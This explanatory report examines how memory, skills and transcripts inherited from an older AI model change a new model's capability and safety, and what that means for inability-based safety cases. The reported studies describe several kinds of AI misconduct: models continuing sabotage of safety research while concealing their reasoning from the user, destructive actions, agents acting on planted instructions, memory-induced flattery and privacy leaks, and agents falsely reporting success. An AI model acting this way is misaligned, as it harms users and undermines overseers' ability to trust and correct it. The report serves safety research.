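*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models rewrite skills with no tasks or results to learn from. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, to find problems in skills written by experts and improve the skills. Each model rewrote each skill thirty times in succession, and an agent running on the same model then used the rewritten skills.

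On SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. All six agents ended up doing worse than with the original skills. On a set of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7% after thirty rewrites, below the 81.1% the models achieved with no skill. The loss after one rewrite is the most relevant figure for an upgrade, since few teams would rewrite a library thirty times.

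To find out what the skills had lost, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's. They then divided the original skills into items, such as steps and commands. After thirty rewrites, the models had dropped most of the items they would not have written themselves. Only 23.1% of the items that appeared in none of a model's own ten skills survived, compared with 84.2% of those that appeared in all ten.

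Restoring the lost material confirmed that it mattered. The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 40.2% with the original skills to 25.7% after thirty rewrites. It rose to 34.5% when the researchers restored only the lost items that the model would not have written, and to 30.1% when they restored only the other lost items.

If both models come from the same vendor, a rewrite may lose less from an older model's skills than from an expert's, because the new model might have written much of the same text. But no model would infer from the topic alone that the command hangs on the shop's server, so an untested rewrite could easily remove that fact. The new model would also be unlikely to write the one-file rule. A rewrite might remove both, and the model can't tell from the text which loss is harmless.

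Guo and colleagues' remedy is to keep the skills' original wording, mark the items that the model would not have written, and ask the agent to include them in its plan. This raised the average pass rate by 4.8 points over the original skills. In an inherited store, however, the same method could draw attention to obsolete rules as well as useful commands.

### Deleting, testing or leaving alone

No study seems to have compared these options on the same store after a change of model. The evidence for each comes from different settings.

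The evidence for deletion is strongest for general advice about how to work. Anthropic removed most of a long prompt without a measurable loss, and the coding agents did about as well without instruction files as with them. Deletion is a poor choice for facts that the new model can't easily rediscover. In Xu and colleagues' tests, agents without the necessary memory nearly always failed, while those with an out-of-date memory file succeeded 72% of the time.

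Leaving the files alone requires no work on the day of the upgrade and is safer than an untested rewrite, at least for skills as good as those Guo and colleagues used. But the agent then takes extra steps on every task, and it may do something wrong and report it as a success. Old notes are also hard to repair later if nobody has kept the original conversations.

Rewriting with tests has improved results where researchers have tried it. The tailored skills in the previous section improved only when the system tried each version on the model that would use it. Razmara and colleagues had Qwen3-4B revise merged skills over six rounds, keeping a revision only if the model then followed more rules. It ended up following 92% of the rules that could be satisfied together. With a plain list of both skills' rules, none of the five smaller models had followed more than 79%. Suitable tests are hard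 to find, however. Guo and colleagues warn that a rewrite can pass the tested tasks and still lose something needed elsewhere. If the shop tests its deployment skill in March, it may not notice that a rule about the December sale has disappeared.

OpenAI offers a command that has Codex migrate a project to GPT-5.5, and Willison notes that the command's instructions include light rewriting of prompts. A developer who accepts the changes without testing the product on representative examples is not following OpenAI's own guide.

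For the shop, it makes sense to treat each item differently. The developer can run a set of ordinary tasks with and without the one-file rule, and delete the rule if the results are no worse without it. The server's name and the command that works should stay if a check shows they are still correct. The deployment skill should be tried on a copy of the shop, and someone should check what went online, because the agent's report of success is weak evidence that the release worked.

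## How stored memory changes safe behaviour after an upgrade

The shop's new model can put a new version online with or without the old notes. The old deployment skill may change whether the model asks before doing so, because one of the skill's saved commands skips the confirmation prompt. A test of ability would not detect this, since the release works either way.

Stored memory can pass on both capability and conduct to a new model. Inherited capability is what the new model can do only with the old notes, or does more reliably with them. Inherited conduct is the change those notes make to what the model refuses, discloses or does without permission. Testers measure capability by giving the model a task and as much help as they can, and they measure conduct by making an ordinary request and watching for behaviour nobody asked for.

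Testers can also measure safe behaviour by running each model with and without the memory store, counting violations instead of successes. In an invented example, the old model publishes without asking in 2% of releases with an empty store and 10% with its own notes, while the new model does so in 1% with an empty store and 12% with the old model's notes. The upgrade would make the agent more careful for a new customer, whose store is empty, but less careful for a firm that keeps the old notes.

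### How a harmless note becomes unsafe

Stored memory can make a new model behave unsafely even if nobody wrote anything malicious. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that update their own memory and skills, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that legitimate material becomes unsafe when an agent reuses it for longer, more widely or with more authority than the original situation justified. They write that an update that worked once has "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse". For example, the old model saved the shop's command after a release that a developer may well have been watching, but the new model might run it at night when nobody is there.

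*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that memory can become "silently authoritative", meaning that an agent treats a note left from a passing exchange as established knowledge. An upgrade could plausibly make this worse, because the new model has the note but not the exchange it came from.

### More memory, more violations

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how violations change as ordinary, non-malicious memory builds up. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice saves notes about a patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes details from the first patient's records in its reply.

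On a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations increased over time both for an agent with memory and for one without, because the emails became more sensitive. Counting violations over time would therefore be a misleading way to measure the effect of memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead froze a copy of the memory after every 200 messages and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 messages. The agent could read the memory during the test but not add to it.

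The same model, with the same settings, answered each test message once with memory and once without. A violation counted as memory-induced only under three conditions:

- An automated judge rated the reply with memory unsafe.
- The judge rated the matching reply without memory safe.
- The unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved from memory.

The researchers tried eight memory systems in two simulated workplaces, the medical practice and a university registrar's office. The share of test messages that produced a memory-induced violation rose to 30–50% with systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed at roughly 10–20% with a system that favoured recent messages. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, at around 5–15%, but followed the same trend.

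The rise in violations could have come from the amount stored or from the order in which the messages arrived. To find out which, Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the messages before building the memory, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. Violations still generally increased with the amount stored, although one system that organises memory as a tree had a much lower rate after the full shuffle. The content of the store therefore seems to matter more than its order. If that also holds when the model changes, a new model that inherits a year of notes has the risk that comes with a full memory from its first day, while a cold-start test measures that risk with an empty memory.

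Memory systems that retrieved summaries tended to cause more violations than those that retrieved the original text. In one case, two emails gave severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees. The memory system condensed them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure nobody had authorised. The notes a new model inherits are often summaries like this.

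The rates are too high to take literally. The main test set contained only messages on which at least one memory system had failed in a pilot, though a random set showed the same trend at lower rates. The judge was also too strict. In a check of 855 pairs of replies, it labelled 161 violations as memory-induced, and a human annotator agreed with 81 of them.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't depend on how much is in memory, and that the upward trend is therefore real. This is plausible but not certain, because some false alarms occurred when the judge mistook a person's own data for someone else's, and a fuller memory is more likely to contain that person's data.

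Their second experiment avoided the problem because it needed no judge. It used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two agent platforms that run on a user's computer and keep memory in plain text files. The researchers put unique fake credentials in the agent's environment and checked whether they appeared in its replies, files or logs. Before each of 20 developer tasks, they filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine work.

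Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, but these rates represent only two and six tasks. No agent flagged its actions as unsafe.

All four models had the same routine material in memory, but each followed a workflow note it had written itself. The experiment therefore doesn't test what a new model does with its predecessor's note.

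### Personal memories in the wrong conversation

A chat assistant can misuse memory without running any commands. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two such failures. The first is leakage between areas of life, such as when a memory about a user's schooling distorts an answer about their health. The second is what the paper calls memory-induced sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's belief stored in memory even though the question calls for a neutral answer.

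The test had 200 cases for each failure and another 100 in which the model should use the memory. In each case, the model received 4 to 16 short memories about a user, followed by a question. For leakage and flattery, it answered three times and failed if a judge marked any answer as a clear failure. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for flattery.

These rates come from deliberately difficult cases. An automated search looked for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and one bad answer in three counted as a failure. Still, control runs show that memory caused much of the problem. Swapping memories at random between cases cut leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, and removing them substantially reduced flattery.

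Every model received the same memories, so the results allow a cautious comparison of older and newer models from the same company:

| Older and newer model | Leakage | Flattery | Failure to use helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.2 | 13.0% → 4.0% | 88.0% → 59.0% | 53% → 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | 17.5% → 59.0% | 82.0% → 96.0% | 55% → 59% |
| Grok 4 → Grok 4.1 Fast | 86.0% → 56.5% | 100% → 99.5% | 5% → 6% |

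OpenAI's newer model did better than its older one on all three measures. Meta's newer model leaked personal information more than three times as often as its older one and was no better at using helpful memories. A firm could therefore upgrade its model without changing the stored memories and get an assistant that handles personal information worse.

The models in each pair differ in more than age. For example, GPT-5.2 ran at a high reasoning setting, and Grok 4.1 Fast is a variant built for speed. The memories came from other models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the newer model in each pair didn't read memories written by the older one. The test therefore compares successive models on a shared store, which is close to an upgrade but leaves out any effect of how the older model writes memories.

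Withholding memories from the model reduces these failures, but it also withholds memories that would have helped. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that passed on only memories similar enough to the question. At its strictest setting, average leakage fell from 50% to 0% and flattery from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

### Instructions planted by an outsider

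Some stores contain material planted on purpose. In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 328 cases in which an outsider's harmful instruction gets into memory, a skill, a tool or a shared file, and a user's innocent request later leads the agent back to it. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent caused the harm, so suspicious wording or a failed attempt wasn't enough. They ran every agent in the most permissive mode that works without human approval.

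Across seven agent products, each with one model, between 1.3% and 13.4% of attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues then kept Claude Code as the harness and changed only the model:

| Model in Claude Code | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 53.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 54.3% |

The rate also depended on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 4.0% in OpenAI's Codex, about a quarter of its rate in Claude Code.

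Safety also varied with the kind of stored material. Zhang and colleagues scored each run by how far the attack got, from 100 if the agent never touched the harmful material to 0 if the whole attack succeeded. Codex had the best overall score of the seven products, 62.3, and the worst score for skills, 47.0.

A control experiment with Haiku 4.5 confirmed that storage was part of the cause. The full attack succeeded in 25.8% of 279 cases. The rate fell to 2.5% when the harmful instruction never reached the store and to 1.8% when the researchers cleaned the store before the innocent request.

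Each trial began with a clean state, and in most trials the same model handled both the early and later sessions. No memory store passed from an older model to a newer one, and none of the Claude models in the table is a direct successor to another. The table is still relevant to upgrades because it shows how much the choice of model matters when the harness stays the same. A stored instruction that the old model ignored for months could still work on its replacement, which never saw the suspicious page the instruction came from.

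None of these three studies gave a model the memory store its predecessor had filled through ordinary use and then counted violations, and no one seems to have published such an experiment. The PersistBench pairs come closest.

### When a model continues another's conversation

AI developers and government testers have run a related test, in which the model takes over a conversation already in progress. The clearest account is *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with two models already in use.

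A separate model wrote realistic records of an AI research agent sabotaging safety work at an AI company. AISI cut the records off at various points and gave them to each tested model as if they were the history of its own task. The tested model could then report and correct the sabotage or continue it.

| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
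| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

None of the four sabotaged anything when they started a task from scratch. A cold-start test alone would have shown no difference between them.

Mythos Preview also tended to hide what it was doing. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview's private reasoning disagreed with what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why the rates differ.

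Anthropic has run a similar test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic resampled Claude Code transcripts, which means restarting a recorded session partway through and letting the new model continue it. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in both versions of the test, which differed in the text the model started from. In a separate test of destructive actions on production systems, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5.

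An inherited transcript is like an inherited memory because both show the new model another model's past choices before it acts. This matters in practice because, as AISI points out, when several models share research work, one could inherit a task that another began badly. The same could happen in a coding session that is open when the model is upgraded.

But the transcript presents the earlier steps as the model's own, in the middle of an unfinished task. A memory is usually a short note at the start of a new task, often without the reasoning behind it. A transcript probably influences the model more, since outdated habits did more damage in the tool-change experiments when they were in the conversation than when they were in a memory file. A model may also notice that it didn't write the transcript, an ability AISI calls prefill awareness, and this could change how it behaves in the test.

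A note can do more harm over time even if it influences the agent less strongly, because the agent may read it in every session. If a bad note led to a violation in 1% of sessions, and the sessions were independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 sessions would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. AISI's rates therefore can't serve as estimates of how often a stored note would mislead the same model.

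### Whether a better model resists bad precedents

A newer model may be safer with an old store because its training has taught it to recognise bad behaviour. GPT-5.2's results support this, as does the fall from 3% to 0% between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in AISI's test. Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in both the credential experiment and HarnessSafe, also did worse than the larger Claude models in each.

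A more capable model might follow bad precedents more effectively, because it finds the relevant note more often and carries out its steps more reliably. In PersistBench, models that were better at using helpful memories also leaked and flattered slightly more. Failure to use helpful memory had a correlation of −0.38 with leakage and −0.25 with flattery, but with only 18 models, this could be due to chance. Reasoning had no consistent effect. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 leaked less than the ordinary version, while the reasoning version of Qwen3 leaked more.

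Mythos Preview is the most instructive case because its general conduct improved while its response to one kind of bad precedent got worse. *Section 4a*, another summary of its system card, reports that behaviours related to deception fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6. Yet it continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 5 shows a milder version of the same split. Anthropic's system card reports that it improved over Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but became slightly more susceptible to prefilled text and harmful system prompts.

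So neither expectation holds in general, and a developer can't tell from a model's behaviour without a memory store how it will treat an old one. That seems to depend on what each release learned to resist. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. If the same holds for stored notes, it would respect an old note that forbids changes to the payments code, but would also be more inclined than Opus 5 to believe a note that says the developer has approved skipping the confirmation prompt.

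Resistance also depends on whether the precedent looks bad. AISI's transcripts showed an intent to sabotage in both reasoning and actions, so a well-trained model had something to object to. The agents that exposed credentials were following a routine workflow note, and none of them objected. The shop's deployment skill is much more like that note, because nothing in it suggests that anyone should have been asked.

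## Whether a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability must cover inherited state

Before releasing a new model, developers often cite test results to argue that it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. If the model can do more with an older model's notes than without them, results from tests with an empty memory store may not be enough to support that argument.

### What an inability argument claims

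A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases first came into formal use in the UK's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case covers a system from the start of development to decommissioning.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of safety argument for AI and illustrates them with a diamond that a robber might steal. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security service vouches for its safety (deference). An inability argument claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction.

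In the standard version, the developer has to establish six things:

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has listed ways in which users or the AI itself could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the real thing. A system that fails them could not carry out the listed strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.
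4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out what the system can do.
5. The system will keep failing as it learns, or as people modify it, for as long as the developer plans to run it.
6. The red team is about as good as real users, and the AI, at finding harmful strategies.

The requirement most relevant to inherited state is that the system keep failing after release. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that can't develop biological weapons at first, but might infer steps it hadn't known after online training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. This training changes the model's weights. Notes from the same conversations could have a similar effect without changing the weights, and they would still be there when a stronger model replaced the first one.

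*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. One risk it covers is that an AI system lets a "technical non-expert" find or exploit security flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target computer. If a non-expert using the system scores below the apprentice, the developer concludes that the non-expert would also be less effective than the apprentice in a real attack.

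That conclusion replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about test scores. Goemans and colleagues point out that this works only if the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. A test with an empty store does not represent the conditions for a customer who has used the product for a year.

### Where developers still rely on it

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would argue that models lacked dangerous capabilities, and that later ones would need other arguments because models would eventually cross the thresholds for those capabilities. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the capabilities it tests for, OpenAI wrote that the limitations of its models had until then made it confident that they were safe to deploy.

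For cybersecurity, that confidence lasted less than 18 months. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the Astra model met the framework's highest cyber threshold, Critical. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is too weak to be dangerous in this area, so it has to base its case for safety on its safeguards.

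Developers can still argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability wherever it remains below some threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November 2026, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A High rating is a claim that the model has one dangerous level of capability but lacks the next. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks, Anthropic likewise expects that an early case against the risk of sabotage by AI systems may "rely heavily on capability limitations".

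### What the claim covers

Applied to a product that keeps memory, the inability claim is that capability stays below the threshold for every store the deployed system can realistically hold:

C(M, s) < T for every store s in R

M is the model, T is the threshold, and R is the set of realistic stores. C(M, s) is the highest success rate a realistic user could get from M with store s, using any prompts or extra tools they bring. A cold-start test uses only one store in R, the empty one.

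The empty store always belongs in R, because new customers start with it. So do the stores that earlier models filled through ordinary use, the skill libraries that teams share, and the memories that people import from another company's assistant. A store that somebody has deliberately filled to help with an attack is also realistic if the attackers in question could plausibly produce it.

The claim needs some limit on the inherited state it covers, or it would be trivially false. If a saved skill contains a complete, working attack, almost any model that can run a script will succeed with it. The danger then comes from the script, and if an earlier model wrote it, that model already had the capability. OpenAI's thresholds contain a similar limit. The High threshold for biological weapons depends on how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Inherited state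 is harder to judge when neither the old model nor a person could do much harm with it but a stronger model could.

A claim about "every store" also goes beyond what any test can establish directly. Suppose testers draw 60 stores at random and none takes the model over the threshold. If 5% of all stores would do so, the testers had about a 4.6% chance of missing them all (0.95<sup>60</sup>). They can therefore barely rule out a share of 5%, which would be 50,000 stores in a product with a million.

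Inability arguments already have this problem with attacks, since no red team can try every one. Goemans and colleagues deal with it by testing the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Testers could similarly concentrate on the stores most likely to help with the dangerous task.

### The case for testing inherited state

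The argument that a developer must test more than the empty store has four premises:

1. The inability claim concerns the deployed system.
2. The deployed system includes the stores that the model can read.
3. A store can add more capability than the test's safety margin, which is the distance between the measured capability and the threshold.
4. The testers' own elicitation has not already brought out as much capability as a store would.

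If all four premises are true, a cold-start result below the threshold doesn't show that the product is below it. The first two are about what the claim means, and the other two are about facts that could differ between releases.

### A claim about the weights alone

A developer might answer that its claim covered only the weights it trained and tested in a clean environment, not anything customers later attach to the model. It might add that a test that depends on other people's notes would make it hard to compare one model with the next.

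A claim that excludes inherited state is legitimate, and it suits some threats well. Anthropic's policy asks for a strong argument that people will not become much more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the company's products or steal the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the customers' memories, so a cold-start test approximates the thief's situation, at least at first. But a person who uses the product also gets whatever the product has stored.

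A decision to release a product needs a claim about that product, not only about the model's weights. The standard definition of a safety case refers to a given application in a given operating environment. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns a "tool-augmented model", and the one for biology includes a model connected to laboratory equipment. It would be odd to count a web browser toward a model's capability but exclude the saved procedure for using it.

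A developer can still publish the narrower result, as long as it doesn't present that result as evidence that every deployed version of the model is below the threshold.

### Notes that belong to the user

Users own their notes, so the developer may have no right to read them, and some are stored on machines it can't access. Customers can also write anything in an instruction file. A company that makes a word processor doesn't have to test it with every document its customers might open.

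Ownership affects which stores a developer can use in a test, but not whether the inability claim is true. The claim has always covered things users bring. Clymer and colleagues expect users to connect models to other software, known as scaffolding, that makes them more capable. The users own that software, and a red team won't find the best version of it. The developer must still argue that better scaffolding is unlikely to make the model dangerous, or monitor progress and reassess. The same requirement should apply to stored notes. If anything, the developer has more responsibility for them, since it often designed the memory feature and chose to carry its contents over to the new model.

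A developer could instead reduce the set of realistic stores by deleting agents' notes at each upgrade or by keeping the new model from reading skills that nobody has checked. Clymer and colleagues would class an argument that relies on such a measure as a control argument, because it depends on a restriction the developer imposes. The developer would then have to show that users can't get round the restriction. For example, a customer who has saved a copy of the old notes can paste them back in after a deletion.

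With open weights, the developer gives up even that option. Anyone can run the model with any store, and the developer can't withdraw the model if a dangerous combination turns up. Goemans and colleagues note that the safety case for an open model may therefore need more foresight. A wide safety margin is probably the only practical protection.

### How much a store could add

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much inherited notes add to a model's performance on a dangerous task. The experiments described so far cover tasks such as spreadsheets, customer service and coding. A sceptic can fairly object that developers could test countless things, and that gains in retail customer service are a poor reason to add another test for bioweapons.

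The lack of measurements on dangerous tasks limits how strongly anyone can state the conclusion. But results from ordinary tasks show that the effect is hard to predict. One package of skills and checks raised Claude Opus 5's score by nearly 16 points in one domain and by one point in another, and other skills lowered scores. A developer who assumes that the effect on a dangerous task will be close to zero is also extrapolating without measurements, and in an inability argument the developer has to show that the capability is absent.

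How much this matters depends on the safety margin. Clymer and colleagues use GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, as an example of a system far from dangerous. No realistic set of notes would turn it into a competent attacker, so testing it with inherited state would be a waste of time. Testing a model just below the threshold is worthwhile because inherited state could push it over. In the earlier invented example, an inherited store raised a model's score from 60 to 80, past the threshold of 75.

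A margin that looks wide can also be narrow. Suppose an attack takes five steps, all of which must work, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. The model gets four of the steps right 90% of the time and the remaining one 10% of the time. It completes the whole attack in about 6.6% of attempts:

0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.1 ≈ 0.066

Now a note explains the hard step, and the model gets that one right 90% of the time too:

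0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59

One note has raised the success rate from under 7% to 59%. Whether a note could make a similar difference in real attacks has to be tested, but it is plausible for long tasks, where a single obstacle can stop an otherwise capable agent.

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin on component tasks and on easier versions of the dangerous task. In this example, component tests would show that the model is missing only one step. The developer could then check whether a realistic store might contain that step, which is a much easier question than whether any store might be dangerous. If the model fails at four steps out of five, a single useful note won't be enough for it to complete the task.

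### Strong elicitation as an upper limit

The strongest argument against testing inherited state is that testers already help the model more than any ordinary memory store would. Goemans and colleagues describe the most demanding standard. Testers try many prompts, give the model tools and build agent software around it. They also fine-tune it on relevant examples, and continue until further effort brings little improvement. On this view, a model that still fails after all that will also fail with a weaker aid, such as a year of notes about an online shop.

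This is probably right for most stores but less convincing as a general rule, and developers do not treat their elicitation as an upper limit. OpenAI, for example, regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because prompting methods and agent software keep improving.

Fine-tuning also depends on the examples that testers have. Clymer and colleagues say it can fail if the examples are too few or too similar, if the training goes wrong, if the model can do the task by a method that the examples don't show, or if an advanced model resists the training. Goemans and colleagues add that a state's hackers may have better examples than the testers do, such as a private database of security flaws. The notes of an agent that has spent months testing a company's defences could resemble a small database of that kind. OpenAI offers both GPT-5.6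 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, so a customer whose tools save notes could easily write them with one model and read them with the other.

The amount of elicitation also depends on the attacker the testers have in mind. Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough when the threat comes from unsophisticated people. Inherited state weakens that assumption, because a novice who joins a project or installs a shared skill library can benefit from an expert's work without knowing how to elicit anything.

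Training a model on its own attempts may not reveal its best performance either. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better scripts by most measures with Claude Sonnet 4.6's library than with its own.

Even when elicitation gains more than a store would, an attacker may be able to use both. In this invented example, the threshold is 50%:

| Store | Elicitation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | 20% |
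| Empty | Full | 35% |
| Inherited | None | 30% |
| Inherited | Full | Not tested |

The store adds 10 points and elicitation adds 15, but the larger gain from elicitation doesn't show that it covers the store's effect. If both supply the same missing knowledge, the untested combination will score about 35%. If they supply different things and the gains add up, it will score 45%, and the margin will shrink from 15 points to 5. If each makes the other more effective, the score could be higher still. The testers can't tell which is the case without running the combination.

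This premise is easier to check than the others. A developer could apply its full elicitation to the model with an empty store and with a few of the most relevant filled ones. If the filled stores never raise the score, the developer has good reason to treat the elicited cold-start result as an upper limit for stores of that kind. Until someone does this for dangerous tasks, that upper limit remains an assumption.

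### Why a filled store is not enough either

Tests with inherited memory and skills should not replace tests without them, because inherited state can lower a model's score. For example, a skill drawn from a weak model's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's spreadsheet score by 2.0 points. Testers who ran GPT-5.4 only with that skill would have underestimated what it could do.

Notes inherited from an earlier model could make a new model seem less capable of a dangerous task than it is. They might lead it to a slow method that uses up its time limit, or wrongly record that an approach doesn't work because the old model couldn't carry it out. They might also contain the old model's refusals and warnings, which could make the new model less willing to try. A low score would then reflect the model's conduct rather than its ability. To avoid mistaking refusal for inability, OpenAI tests a version of each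 model that almost never refuses the test requests, but refusals in inherited notes could make that version refuse more often.

An attacker can discard unhelpful notes and start with an empty store. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore be based on the model's highest score across all realistic stores, including the empty one. If a model scores 40% with an empty store and 32% with an inherited one, the developer should report 40%. The average, 36%, would understate what an attacker can get by using the empty store.

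A store may also be irrelevant to the developer's chosen test. Notes on one company's network might help a great deal in an attack on that company, but they won't help with a capture-the-flag challenge on an unrelated computer, so a warm start would show no gain on that challenge. Finding no gain is informative only if the store contains something that could help with the task.

### What an older model's record is worth

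Finding a new model safe with an empty store doesn't show that it will be safe with a store left by an older model. This is true even if the older model worked with that store for a year and never came close to doing anything dangerous.

A new model can exceed a capability threshold with a filled store even if it scores below the threshold with an empty one and the old model scores below it with either. Suppose the threshold is 50%. The old model scores 30% with an empty store and 45% with a filled one, and the new model scores 45% with an empty store. If the filled store adds the same 15 points for the new model as for the old, the new model will score 60% with it. This requires no interaction between model and store.

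A new model and inherited notes could be more dangerous together than separately, for example if the notes describe a long procedure that only the new model can complete. The old model would have shown no dangerous capability with those notes because it couldn't follow them.

A year without incidents is even weaker evidence, because it depends on what people asked the old model to do as well as on what it could do. If nobody asked it for help with an attack, its record contains almost no information about whether it could have helped.

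Developers sometimes let one result cover several models. Anthropic's policy allows a single analysis to cover a broad category of models, so that not every release needs a new one. OpenAI's framework has a narrower rule for models derived from an earlier one, for example by fine-tuning or by distillation into a smaller model. If the earlier model was below the High threshold, the derived one will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. Both approaches are sensible ways to save effort, but when a model inherits state, a modest improvement in following long instructions could matter more than it appears to in tests with an empty store.

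The old model's result gives some reason to worry less about the store if that model scored well below the threshold with a store and gained almost nothing from it, and if the new model fails for the same reasons. Someone still has to examine how both models fail to make that judgment.

### What developers' own frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers a new or changed deployment if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the company hasn't already addressed. It gives four examples:

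- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- any AI agent that is substantially more capable than existing ones
- a significant change in how an existing model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding "significant new features", if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- a small update or a distilled model with an unexpectedly large increase in capability

A new frontier model therefore triggers testing, and launching a memory feature might too. Gradually adding notes to a memory store fits none of the examples, because OpenAI doesn't deploy anything when a customer's agent saves one.

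Under the framework's elicitation standard, tests should approximate everything that the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model. OpenAI runs them with the most capable settings and the best agent software available at the time. If an attacker could realistically use an inherited store, a test without one falls short of that standard. But the framework's rules on measuring capability do not mention stored memory or skills, so a tester could follow them and still start every run with an empty store.

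OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It doesn't seem to have published a replacement yet, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes some of the changes in practice. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

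At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Inherited state could enter as early as the internal stage, since employees use the models for practical work and their agents may already have notes from earlier models. Public release is the last stage, but the stores of inherited state keep growing after it.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 sets four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Each threshold describes what "AI systems" can do, and none mentions stored memory. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety but doesn't specify how. The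 policy therefore doesn't require a test with inherited stores, though it also doesn't exempt a developer whose argument depends on leaving them out.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment when a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That distance works as a safety margin, and it has to be large enough to allow for, among other things, the effect of a store of memory and skills left by earlier models.

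The ownership objection does not apply to the threshold for automated research. One way Anthropic's models could reach that threshold is by becoming able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A research agent would presumably do that work using the project notes and skills the company has built up. The developer owns those stores, so it can test new models on them without reading anyone else's notes. Testing a model with an empty store would be like assessing a new employee on their first day without access to the company's documents.

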